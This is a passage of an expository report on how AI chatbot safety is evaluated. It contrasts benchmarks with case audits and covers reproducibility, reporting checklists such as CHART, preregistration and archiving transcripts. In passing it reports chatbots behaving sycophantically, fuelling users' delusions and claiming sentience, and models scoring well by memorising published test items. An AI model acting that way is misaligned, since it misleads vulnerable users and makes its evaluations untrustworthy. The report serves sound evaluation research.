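Machine-learning researchers have tried for years to make model tests repeatable, mostly by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a fixed method of scoring the answers. A benchmark makes it easy for someone else to run the same test, but the second score may still differ from the first, and both may measure something other than safety.

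### How a benchmark makes results comparable

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses SORRY-Bench, a typical safety benchmark. It has 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 kinds of harm, such as financial crime and self-harm. The tester sends them all to a model, and a second model, trained on replies that people had labelled, decides whether each reply gives substantial help. The score is the percentage of replies that do.

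A benchmark gives every model the same requests, so a difference between two scores can't come from one model having had harder ones. Shared software sends the requests and computes the score, so each laboratory doesn't have to write its own. Careful testers also state their settings, repeat the test with several random seeds and publish logs of the replies. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts public benchmarks, whose results others can check, with the anecdotal method of asking a model some questions and forming an impression.

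A case audit is more systematic than that, but it differs from a benchmark at nearly every step:

| | Benchmark | Case audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One reply or task, scored and then averaged with the rest | A whole conversation |
| Choice of items | Hundreds or thousands, fixed in advance and the same for every model | A few, written for one product and one kind of user |
| Number of runs | Often one per item, sometimes several | Often one per conversation |
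| System tested | Usually a model, through an API or on the tester's computer | Usually the product, with its account settings |
| Scoring | Automatic, by matching answers or by a judge model | People reading with a codebook |
| What is published | Items, code and scores, sometimes every reply | A report with excerpts, sometimes full transcripts |
| Typical failure | A precise score that measures the wrong thing | A striking example that may not be typical |

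### Studies that nobody could rerun

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) checked how often benchmark-style studies can be repeated. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, they examined 85 papers from two leading 2024 conferences. The papers measured things like how well a model translates computer code. Thirty-five had no code or data, and another 15 had materials too incomplete to recover.

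The team then tried to repeat the studies that used OpenAI's models. Of 69 such papers, 18 seemed to have complete materials, and the team got five of those to run. It repeated each of the five up to 30 times, partly reproduced the results of two, and could not reproduce those of the other three.

One paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9 percent of a set of Python programs correctly. A team that reran the test 15 times never got a success rate above 56 percent. The paper didn't specify which version of GPT-4 was used, so the team had to pick one. The gap could come from the version, the supporting software or a mistake in the original study.

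Most obstacles were ordinary, such as missing files and unspecified software versions. The only obstacle specific to commercial models was that OpenAI had withdrawn some of them. ACM badges were little help. Half of the papers with a "reusable" badge had materials that, a year later, were incomplete, didn't run or lacked adequate instructions.

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) re-examined a small comparison of eight open models. Within ten weeks of the measurements, providers had withdrawn four of the eight services, so nobody could rerun the study as specified.

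Readers can still read the transcripts of a case audit after the model is retired, but an audit that omits a prompt or the model version is as hard to reproduce as a benchmark with a missing script.

### The same benchmark, a different score

Complete materials don't guarantee a stable result. Fraser and colleagues tested two small models, each in its original form and after further training on harmless questions and answers. They ran SORRY-Bench five times on each version at a temperature of 0.7. The scores varied enough between runs, especially after the extra training, that a researcher's conclusion could depend on whether a run was "lucky" or "unlucky".

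Training added more variation. The researchers trained five copies of a small Llama model on the same data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one copy fulfilled 73 percent of the unsafe requests and another 82 percent. A developer who tested a new safeguard on one copy of each version could easily mistake a difference of this size for the safeguard's effect.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports an even wider spread for LiveMCPBench, which tests whether models can complete tasks with software tools. In 23 full runs of the same 95 tasks, the score ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent, with a mean of 69.4 and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If each task had independently had a 69.4 percent chance of success, the standard deviation would have been 4.7 points. Tasks that reliably succeed or reliably fail should bring it well below that. Reusing the same tasks therefore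 barely reduced the variation in the score. This is partly because the judge writes new criteria for each task in every run.

A benchmark's total score can also stay steady while individual verdicts change. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that when the judge model of the Arena-Hard benchmark rescored the same replies with nothing changed, the total moved by about one point, but 21.2 percent of the individual outcomes changed. Most of these changes cancelled out. This matters little to someone who needs only the total, but a case auditor may publish a single verdict. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which covers safety in conversations of several turns, found its judge highly consistent over three rescorings, but that check also used average scores, so it could have missed changes of this kind.

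Choices that seem purely technical can decide which model looks safer. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three small open models on five safety-related benchmarks, varying the prompt template, the number of worked examples, the sampling and the scoring, all within the range that other researchers use. On every benchmark, some change of settings reversed the order of two models. On XSTest, which measures needless refusals, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared.

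They also tested one model in three popular software packages with nominally identical settings, and its scores on one benchmark differed by 22.7 points. The packages were measuring slightly different things. For example, one compared the probabilities of complete answers, while another compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. Larger models may be less sensitive to such choices, but a benchmark's name isn't enough to identify which test was run.

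### A benchmark that image size could pass

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) audited six benchmarks that test whether a model notices danger in a picture. In one, MSSBench chat, a user asks an ordinary question, such as which camera settings suit moving trains, and the picture shows either a rail yard from above or the view of someone standing on the track.

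On one image-safety benchmark, labeling every picture with a side longer than 640 pixels unsafe was right 82.3 percent of the time. This matched or beat six of seven commercial models, and the seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 88.4 percent. The benchmark's creators had taken the safe pictures from an existing photo collection and the unsafe ones from the web, and the unsafe ones were usually larger.

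Barrios and Barrios then selected 88 pairs of pictures that matched in size. The rule fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing, but most of the commercial models scored about as well as before. These models had probably not been relying on size, but nobody could have known this from the original scores.

A case auditor can accidentally build a similar shortcut into her personas. If the distressed ones all write short, misspelled messages and the calm ones write tidy paragraphs, the chatbot may be responding to the writing style instead of the distress.

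### What benchmarks leave out

The picture benchmarks also show that a model can distinguish dangerous scenes from safe ones when labeling them, yet warn users about both at nearly the same rate. When Barrios and Barrios asked two small models to label scenes, both gave the dangerous scene a higher probability of being unsafe in at least 92 percent of 150 pairs. But when the models answered the user's question, one of them included a warning for 25 percent of the dangerous scenes and 26 percent of the safe ones, and its reply to the train-track scene explained shutter speeds.

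Most benchmarks also don't test the chat product that people use. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical items through the API and the chat window of seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sent each item through both within seconds and repeated it five times. Scores on the nine benchmarks were on average 3.4 points higher through the API. The rankings of the seven systems agreed only partly, with an average rank correlation of 0.52, where 1 means the same order.

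The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse in the chat window than through the API. Adding the system prompts that circulate publicly for these products barely narrowed the gaps, and changing the temperature didn't help. Wang and colleagues can't be sure that the chat window and the API used the same model, so a difference in models may explain part of the gap, though the gap affects users whatever its cause.

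The gap between API and chat-window results varies in direction, so an auditor can't correct an API score by subtracting a fixed amount. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) adapted a benchmark in which a language model plays a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas for 20 turns. Research assistants copied the messages into ChatGPT by hand, and the team ran the same 14 scenarios through the API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window, whereas GPT-5 showed somewhat more in the chat window. When the team retested one API service two months later, the result had reversed.

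Each scenario ran only once per model and interface, so any single comparison is weak evidence. But the longer format did show that conversations with nearly the same overall level of a behaviour could develop very differently from turn to turn, which an average can't show. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) gives another reason to test long conversations. In the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, declarations of romantic interest and the chatbot's claims to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. The study can't show whether these messages prolonged the conversations or resulted from their length, but a benchmark of single questions would probably miss them.

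It is often unclear what a benchmark is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks. About a fifth did not define what they measured, and nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contested ("harmlessness" is one of the paper's examples). Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

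Published test items can also end up in a model's training data. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes a test in which researchers wrote new school mathematics problems to match a well-known public set. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. Keeping items secret avoids this but prevents outsiders from checking them. Ulurmak and Kurban suggest combining a stable set with fresh, hidden items. A case auditor's new scenarios are fresh until she publishes them, after which a company could fix its chatbot's responses to those prompts and little else.

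### Choosing the evidence after seeing it

Supporters of benchmarks can reply that case audits are worse for comparing products. Common Sense Media and CCDH use different personas, prompts and standards of harm, so nobody can rank two products by comparing one organisation's report with the other's. An auditor who picks her own scenarios can also choose which product looks worse. Suppose two chatbots each fail in 20 percent of scenarios, independently of each other. In about three of every 20 scenarios, only the first will fail. If the auditor publishes only those three, the second chatbot will look flawless even though it fails as often as the first.

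This objection is right about selection, but a fixed set of items only partly solves the problem. Someone who wants a particular model to win can still choose settings that favor it, as the reversals in *SafetyRepro* show. In both kinds of test, the best protection is preregistration, which means writing down the procedure before seeing the results.

Barrios and Barrios did this for every analysis, usually with a prediction of the outcome, and their paper lists the failed predictions in 30 entries. They expected any two of their three judge models to agree on at least 85 percent of answers, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on 77 percent. They also expected neither Claude model to beat the image-size rule by more than two points, but Opus 5.5 beat it by six. In one entry, they concede that the check was badly designed. Such a list lets readers tell which results surprised the researchers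 and which explanations they came up with afterwards.

Written criteria need the same protection, because people can easily reword them to fit the replies. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its prompts, predictions, pass criteria and scoring scripts before collecting any data. Its software stopped if the provider returned a model identifier other than the planned one.

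However, a researcher can try out prompts on an existing model before registering them, which isn't possible with the patients in a future drug trial. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, therefore propose registering a study and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested the idea on questions with known answers, such as how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by an AI (there should be none). About 73 percent of the time, a combination of prompt and settings that produced a false result on one model did not do so on the next.

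A safety auditor can't copy this directly. The number of AI-written reviews in 2020 is the same whichever model counts them, but she is studying the model itself. If a failure disappears in the next version, her original finding may still have been correct, because the company may have fixed the problem. She can instead explore freely, register the prompts and criteria she settles on, and then collect new runs from the same version. Only the new runs would count towards a rate.

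### SimpleAudit

SimpleAudit, a free program that Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) present in *When No Benchmark Exists*, combines features of both kinds of test. They had in mind a Norwegian public agency that must choose between language models although no suitable Norwegian safety benchmark exists. The agency writes a pack of scenarios. In each one, an auditor model plays the user for several turns, and a judge model grades the transcript from 0, a critical failure, to 4. The overall score is

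$$\text{Score}=\frac{100}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i$$

where $N$ is the number of scenarios and $s_i$ is the grade for scenario $i$. The program reports the share of zeros separately, because a good average can hide a few severe failures.

No correct grades existed for comparison, so Gautam and colleagues first tested whether the score could separate models known to differ. They compared ordinary models with altered copies that had lost their tendency to refuse. With capable auditor and judge models, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model outscored a randomly chosen run of its altered copy at least 89 percent of the time. This is a fairly easy test, since an agency would rarely have to choose between models that differ so much.

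Next, they tried different models in each role and measured how much each role affected the score. They used partial $\eta^2$, which divides the variation due to one factor by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. Partial $\eta^2$ was 0.52 for the model under test, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These figures imply that the auditor and judge together caused about two-thirds as much variation as the model under test. A stronger auditor wasn't always better. When GPT-5 played the user, it drove scores so low that the differences between the safer models disappeared.

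The evidence on reruns is weaker than it looks. For the ordinary models, the score from one run differed from the ten-run score by 8.3 points on average, and the score from nine runs differed by only 0.9. But those nine runs were among the ten. Leaving out one run always moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it, so the 0.9 is just a ninth of the 8.3. The scores from two separate sets of ten runs would typically differ by about 4 points. The validation also used only one pack of eight scenarios, so it can't show how much the score depends on which scenarios the agency writes.

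Gautam and colleagues then compared two families of models, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. Borealis scored higher at all four sizes, by 0.8 to 14.2 points. The largest Borealis model failed critically in 15.3 percent of cases, and the largest Gemma model in 22.8 percent. In the language category, though, Borealis had more critical failures than Gemma at three of the four sizes. Borealis was still not very safe overall, with a best score of only 43.7 out of 100. Gautam and colleagues accept only comparisons made with the same scenarios, auditor, judge and settings, and they reject using the score as a safety certificate.

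### What auditors can borrow

Several benchmark practices work unchanged in a case audit. An auditor comparing two products can use the same scenarios for both, record the settings automatically, keep every run and write down her predictions. She can also have the judge score the same replies twice, which takes little effort and shows how far to trust a single verdict.

Other benchmark practices need adapting. Instead of fixed items, she can use fixed scenarios with decision rules for the follow-up messages, and she can start fresh chats instead of repeating seeds. Automatic scoring can sort many replies, but people should read those the findings depend on. If she borrows SimpleAudit's test with known safer and less safe models, she should choose models that differ in safety about as much as the products she wants to compare. She should preregister the rates and comparisons she plans to report,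 but she can still follow up something unexpected and label it as exploratory.

A single overall score doesn't fit a case audit. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that a benchmark samples from a declared set of situations, whereas open-ended testers search for failures and change direction when they find one. An average over conversations chosen this way doesn't estimate how often users come to harm.

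## What should a published audit report?

The closest existing standard for reporting a case audit is CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, a 2025 checklist for studies that test chatbots' health advice. Many case audits cover health too, since questions about fasting, drugs or self-harm are health questions. But CHART is better suited to studies that grade answers to a list of questions than to studies built on long conversations.

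### Where CHART came from

*Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 studies of chatbots' health advice published within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Only one fully described the version of the model it tested, and 121 gave no reason for their choice of chatbot. Fewer than 40 percent reported basic facts such as the date of the test, the number of chat sessions or the number of prompts.

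Huo, Collins and colleagues turned these omissions into a checklist, described in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025). They drew up 120 candidate items from the review and put them to a Delphi survey, in which experts vote in rounds and see the results of each round before the next. Of 1,043 people invited, 531 took part in both rounds. A panel of 48, including four patient partners, then discussed the items for 12 hours over three meetings, and researchers tried out the draft on published studies. The final checklist has 12 items, divided into 39 subitems. Six journals published it simultaneously, according to *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (2025), its entry in the EQUATOR Network's library of reporting guidelines.

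A vote shows what experts consider important, which isn't the same as showing what a second team would need to repeat a study. Still, most of the items are things a second team would obviously want:

- *Model:* the name and version of the model and the chatbot, with the date of release or last update.
- *Prompts:* the full wording, the sources, the people who wrote them and how the wording changed during development.
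- *Queries:* the access route, the dates, the city and country, whether prompts had separate chat sessions, and every reply.
- *Evaluation:* the standard for a good answer, the number and background of the evaluators, and whether they knew which chatbot had written each reply.
- *Data and interests:* the location of the data, the study protocol, the funding and any conflicts of interest.

The city and country matter because a company may vary its features or rules by location. An auditor who connects through a virtual private network should mention it, since the service may treat her as a user in another country.

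### What compliance looks like

A study in the *Journal of the Medical Library Association* includes a completed form, *CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*. The researchers tested the free web versions of five chatbots. They named the version of four, including GPT-4o and Grok-3, but wrote "version not specified" for Microsoft's Copilot. They gave the dates and cities, reported that all 450 replies were valid, entered zero for repeat queries, and explained why they had no reference standard for a correct answer.

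That zero is useful because it makes clear that the study can't show how much each chatbot's answers vary by chance. It also shows the limits of a reporting checklist, since a study can comply with CHART without repeating anything. Huo, Collins and colleagues describe CHART as a reporting guideline, not a tool for judging a study's quality.

The chatbots' answers were collected between 24 January and 24 April 2025. OpenAI began releasing the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic on 24 April, so the date range doesn't show whether any answers came from the new version. Reporting the date and time of each session would show this.

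### Has reporting improved?

Huo, Collins and colleagues expect CHART to help because reporting improved after earlier guidelines came out. The best evidence on language models so far is discouraging, though it concerns an older checklist. That checklist, TRIPOD-LLM, was published on 25 July 2024 and covers medical studies that develop or evaluate language models. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared 124 radiology studies published before that date with 122 published from then to the end of 2024. The share that gave the exact model version hardly changed (27 percent before, 29 percent after), while the share that gave their full prompts fell from 52 to 30 percent, mostly because more studies printed only examples.

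This is a weak test of the checklist. The second period lasted only five months, so many of those authors had probably finished their work before TRIPOD-LLM appeared. Many researchers may also be unaware of such guidelines. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), which proposes a checklist for studies of medical summaries, reports that 211 of 216 such studies didn't mention any reporting standard.

Some recent studies of health advice report well. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* (2026), which follows CHART, specifies that it compares products as configured in their web interfaces, not the underlying models. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* (2026) warns that replies collected over five days don't establish "stable model rankings" or "repeatable performance". A case auditor could copy both statements almost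 word for word, though two studies can't show that average reporting quality has risen.

### Guidance from other fields

Software engineers have written the most detailed rules. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) requires researchers to publish all their prompts and recommends that they publish full logs of their sessions where privacy allows. The guidelines compare these logs to interview transcripts, because a chatbot, like a person, may answer the same question differently two months later. They also suggest keeping a changelog of each prompt revision and the reason for it.

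They advise reviewers to accept studies of products whose workings are secret, provided the researchers fully disclose their own instruments. This principle suits case audits well. An auditor can't publish a system prompt that the company hides, but she must still publish her codebook. Their recommendation to test an open model alongside a commercial one is less useful for an audit of one company's product.

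TRIPOD-LLM emphasizes fairness and the setting in which people will use a model. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied it to studies of kidney medicine and found that few had addressed either. But *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* points out that TRIPOD-LLM and similar checklists don't deal specifically with qualitative research. The extension, COREQ+LLM, is still in development and is meant to fill that gap for qualitative studies that use language models. An auditor who has a judge model code her transcripts could use it, but she would still need other guidance for the conversations themselves.

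Governments have concentrated on automated tests. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft that covers choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft. It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring first, and to record every change to the test, the reason for it and its effect on the results. But it excludes adversarial testing and propensity evaluations. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which is what most case audits examine.

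The CARE guideline for medical case reports is closest in spirit to a case audit, because a case report also describes one case in detail. Doctors have long valued such reports, and *The CARE (CAse REport) guidelines and the standardization of case reports* (2013) quotes the physician William Osler's advice to "always note and record the unusual". CARE has 13 items, including a timeline, the patient's perspective and informed consent. According to *Tracing Data Journeys Through Medical Case Reports*, CARE's designers tried to balance detail against the brevity that makes case reports attractive. *Writing a Case Report or Case Series* adds that readers need to understand "why decisions were made", but few chatbot studies explain their testers' decisions.

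The timeline item seems easy to satisfy. *A systematic review of the role of clozapine* checked 12 psychiatric case reports against CARE, and all 12 had a satisfactory timeline, though only two adequately covered the patient's perspective. CARE has no item for discarded runs because a doctor can't restart a patient's case and choose which attempt to publish.

| Guidance | Most useful part for a case audit | What an auditor has to add |
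|---|---|---|
| CHART | Dates, places, chat sessions and blinding of evaluators | Account history and the course of long conversations |
| Baltes and colleagues | Full session logs and a changelog for prompts | The tester's reasons during a conversation |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Fairness and the setting of use | Anything specific to interpretation |
| NIST and the international network | A definition of the target in advance, and the effect of each change to the test | Adversarial conversations and tests of propensity |
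| CARE | A timeline and the reasons for decisions | Repeated and discarded runs |

### Four gaps

None of these guidelines covers account history well. Authors who follow CHART report whether they ran each prompt in a separate chat session. But if the chatbot's memory is on, an auditor could truthfully report 20 separate sessions even though the twentieth depended on the other 19. *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies of health chatbots, 17 of which didn't report how the chatbot handled earlier conversation or retrieved material.

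*The tester's decisions* are also easy to lose. A complete log contains every message she sent, but not the ones she rejected or her reasons for continuing after a refusal. If she followed decision rules, she can publish them and list each departure. If she improvised, she can briefly note her reason beside each message that changed the direction of the conversation, preferably on the same day.

CHART's diagram has a space for missing or invalid replies, but auditors may also discard valid runs. They may drop a conversation because it was a pilot, the app crashed, a fixed script stopped making sense, or nothing interesting happened. The last reason distorts a reported rate the most, so the report should give a separate count for each reason. Readers can't tell from a total such as "We excluded 40 runs" whether the auditor had a bad internet connection or was searching for the worst result.

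Finally, readers need to know *why the auditor chose the transcripts quoted*. Of the same 38 health studies, 32 printed examples of dialogue but only 13 fully reported their prompts, so readers often see an example without the information they need to judge it. Baltes and colleagues recommend representative examples when full logs can't be published, but a writer can call almost anything representative. Labelling an excerpt as the worst reply, the clearest one or a random choice is more informative. An auditor who prints the worst reply could also print one drawn at random from the rest.

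### A minimum report

The ten items below combine the most useful parts of the existing guidelines with the four missing details. Nobody has yet voted on these items or tested them the way Huo, Collins and colleagues did with CHART.

In an invented example, two testers at a youth charity want to know how often a chatbot called Fennel gives a 15-year-old instructions for extreme fasting.

| Item | What to report | Invented example |
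|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Existence, rate, pattern or comparison, and what it covers | A rate, for six opening requests from one persona |
| System and access route | Product, version, device, country and anything the company hides | Free phone app, version 8.2, in Leeds, UK. The app doesn't show which model answers |
| Dates | Date and time of every run, and any sign of an update | 5 to 9 October 2026, with times in the log. A reference set sent twice a day showed no change |
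| Account state | Age, plan, memory, personal instructions and earlier use | New account, age 15, free plan, memory off, no personal instructions, no earlier chats |
| Prompts and families | Every wording, its author and any revisions | Two youth workers wrote six openings and revised one after the pilots |
| Runs made and excluded | Every run started, and a count for each reason for exclusion | 71 started. The team excluded eight pilots and three crashes, which left ten runs per opening |
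| Tester rules | Responses to refusals and offers, the stopping point and any departures | After one refusal, she says it is for school. After two, she says she is upset. She stops after eight turns. She broke the rules in two runs, and both count |
| Coding and excerpts | Codebook, readers, agreement, final codes and the reason for each quotation | Two readers coded separately and agreed on 55 of 60 (kappa 0.81). The excerpts are the clearest failure that both marked and a random safe conversation |
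| Company response | What the company received and when, its reply, and any financial ties | The charity sent its findings on 19 October. The company replied that it had since changed a filter. The charity takes no money from AI companies |
| Limits | What the evidence can't show | One persona, one topic and one new account. The result is not a rate for teenagers in general |

Suppose that after discussing their five disagreements, the readers classify 18 of the 60 conversations as harmful. The rate is 30 percent, with a Wilson interval of 20 to 43 percent. The team should also report the count for each opening. If the counts are 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 out of ten, they differ by more than chance would usually produce, and the overall rate alone would not show that one opening led to no harmful conversations.

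The table is nearly a *full version*. To complete it, the team would attach the codebook, the exact prompts, a log with one line per run, each reader's original codes, and the transcripts, subject to any limits on who may see them.

A *short version* can fit under a newspaper article:

> Two testers held 60 conversations with the free Fennel app in Leeds from 5 to 9 October 2026. They used a new account for an invented 15-year-old, with memory off, and followed fixed rules for pressing on after refusals. Two readers judged 18 of the conversations harmful. The testers left out eight pilot runs and three runs in which the app crashed. The quoted conversation is the clearest failure, not a typical one. The company says it has since changed a filter, but the testers have not checked this. The charity takes no money from AI companies. These results do not show how often teenagers receive harmful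 advice from the app.

It mentions all ten items in about 100 words but leaves out the exact prompts and most of the coding details.

### The cost for small teams

Keeping a log takes little time if the auditor does it as she works. At one minute per run, the Fennel team would spend a little over an hour on its 71 entries. A second reader needs more time. If each conversation takes five minutes to read and code, 60 of them take five hours. A team that can't spare five hours could give the second reader a random 20 conversations, which would take less than two hours, and report that its estimate of agreement is rough.

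Huo, Collins and colleagues suggest using CHART early in the writing of a study, but a case auditor needs her list before the first run because details are harder, and sometimes impossible, to reconstruct later. By the time she starts writing, she may no longer be able to find out whether memory was on or how many chats she closed because they were unproductive.

Researchers disagree about how much reporting is reasonable. Baltes and colleagues call for full disclosure and contrast this with guidelines by Navarro and colleagues for research on human-computer interaction. Navarro's group considers authors' time, costs and page limits, and recommends disclosing a prompt according to how central it is to the paper's claims.

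A reasonable compromise for case audits is to let the kind of claim determine how much to publish. A journalist who claims only that a chatbot can behave in a certain way needs to publish the short version and the complete transcript of that one conversation. Roose had done most of this when *The New York Times* published his whole exchange with Bing. An auditor who reports a rate or a comparison needs to publish the full version, because readers can't check either from an excerpt. For a claim about a pattern, the complete transcript is enough if the claim covers a single conversation, but an auditor who says that the pattern is general has to report all the conversations in which she looked for it.

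An auditor sometimes has a good reason to withhold exact prompts, because they may help other people obtain dangerous instructions. She can describe such prompts in general terms and say that she has withheld the wording. She has no comparable reason to withhold the number of runs or the account's age setting.

It is less clear who would make auditors do any of this. *Tracing Data Journeys Through Medical Case Reports* cites evidence that case reports become more complete when a journal adopts a guideline. But many case audits appear on an organisation's own website, where no journal editor can insist on a checklist. News editors could ask for the short version before they repeat an audit's main figure. The short version would have shown them the limits of the figure behind the headline that AI gave harmful advice "Half the Time".

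## What should be archived, and who may see it?

If a company withdraws a chatbot, nobody can repeat a case audit of it the way a chemist can usually repeat an experiment with the same chemicals. The auditor's files are then the only evidence left, and anything she didn't save is lost.

The audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues is already close to this point. Anthropic removed Claude Sonnet 4.5, the least concerning of the nine chatbots, from its API on 30 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. It will remove Claude Opus 4.5, which judged the conversations, on 22 January 2027. OpenAI will shut off GPT-5, also one of the nine, on 11 December. Other cloud companies may offer the Claude models for longer, but a second team will soon be able to do little more than reread the 810 conversations.

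### How long models stay available

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and it gave 61 days for Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants such as those tuned for chat, and as little as two weeks for previews. OpenAI doesn't always seem to keep this promise. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would retire two GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027, three months later. Auditors should check a snapshot's retirement date before choosing it.

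Models can disappear from the product well before they leave the API. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 13 February 2026 as the date for GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT, about seven months after CCDH tested it there. Windows Report's *OpenAI Cleans Up ChatGPT Lineup, Drops GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models* adds that OpenAI planned to move existing conversations to GPT-5.2. An auditor who continued an old GPT-4o chat after that would have got a different model's reply in the same transcript.

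A retired model still exists as long as someone keeps its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, but it doesn't promise that outsiders can use them. It acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies, but argues that the cost of serving old models rises roughly in line with their number. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which retired in January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model remains available to paying users, and to others by request through the API, but Anthropic doesn't commit to doing the same for later models. OpenAI's deprecation policy includes no promise about weights, though some customers may be able to pay for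 dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

An article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), describes a proposal from some users that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights but keep its training data and methods secret. This would let auditors run the model again. However, Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both defend restricting access to weights as a way to prevent misuse. Publishing the weights also wouldn't recreate the product, because the system prompt, filters and routing are separate from them.

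### What to keep

*The New York Times* published Roose's whole exchange with Bing, including the polite and rather dull opening. Jones and his co-authors later needed that opening to show how the chatbot's manner had changed. If the newspaper had printed only the declaration of love, they couldn't have traced the refused repairs or the growing repetition. An auditor can't predict what later readers will look for, so she should keep even the conversations in which nothing seemed to happen.

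| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| Every conversation in full, including pilots and uneventful runs | Rates depend on all the runs, and a later reader may look for a different pattern |
| Screen recordings | They capture warnings, pop-ups and text that the product deletes |
| The company's data export | It holds the text in a form that software can search and compare |
| Images of the settings pages | They show the age, plan and memory settings at the time |
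| Start and end times, with the time zone | They place each run before or after an update |
| Version labels on screen, or the model name and all parameters for an API | The same product name can cover several systems |
| The company's published system prompt and release notes, as they stood that day | The company may overwrite them |
| Every version of the codebook, and each reader's original codes | Later readers can recode the replies and compare |

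Investigators of war crimes face a similar problem, because posts and videos often vanish from the internet. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, from the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR), sets a minimum record for a web page that may become evidence in court: its address, its source code and a full-page capture with the date and time. The record should also include the collector's name, the computer's internet address and any invented identity the collector used. Investigators should synchronise the computer's clock with a time server. In a case audit, a clock that is an hour wrong could make a run from after an update appear to come before it, or vice versa.

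Some information, such as token probabilities, is available only during the run. Berry's LLMbench gets these probabilities by sending the prompt again, so they may belong to a different reply from the one the reader first saw. An auditor who wants the probabilities for a particular reply has to request both together.

APIs also change. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the API version dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include it now fail under that version. An old script may no longer run, but it still documents what the auditor did if she saved the API version with it.

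OHCHR advises investigators to store an untouched original apart from their working copies and to log everyone who has handled it. It also repeats IT experts' usual advice to keep three copies on at least two types of storage, with one copy in another place. A small team could do this with a laptop, an external drive and a deposit in a research repository.

### Is the transcript genuine?

If a company suggests that an auditor made up a damaging reply, a screenshot alone can't do much to refute this, because anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser before taking one. A continuous screen recording is harder to fake, especially if it starts on the settings page and shows the auditor opening a new chat. It would also capture text like Bing's vanishing lists, which a transcript saved afterwards might lack.

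A *share link* is better evidence of a chat's wording, since the page comes from the company's server. It doesn't show the account's age setting or what was in the chatbot's memory, so a hidden instruction could still explain the reply. A link from a personal ChatGPT account shows a snapshot, but OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* warns that a link from a company workspace can include messages added later. Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats* explains that Claude's snapshot leaves out attached files and the raw data from connected tools, so a reader may not see everything the model received.

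The owner of a share link can also retitle or delete it at any time, according to OpenAI's *How to Update a Shared Link*. The auditor can save the page to a public web archive on the day of the test, which gives readers a copy that neither she nor the company controls.

A *data export* covers the whole account. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes it as a ZIP file with the conversations in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, a third-party guide, says each conversation has a branching structure that can hold regenerated replies. According to OpenAI's *Data Export*, the file also lists shared links with their conversation IDs, so a checker can match a public link to the exported conversation and compare the two word for word.

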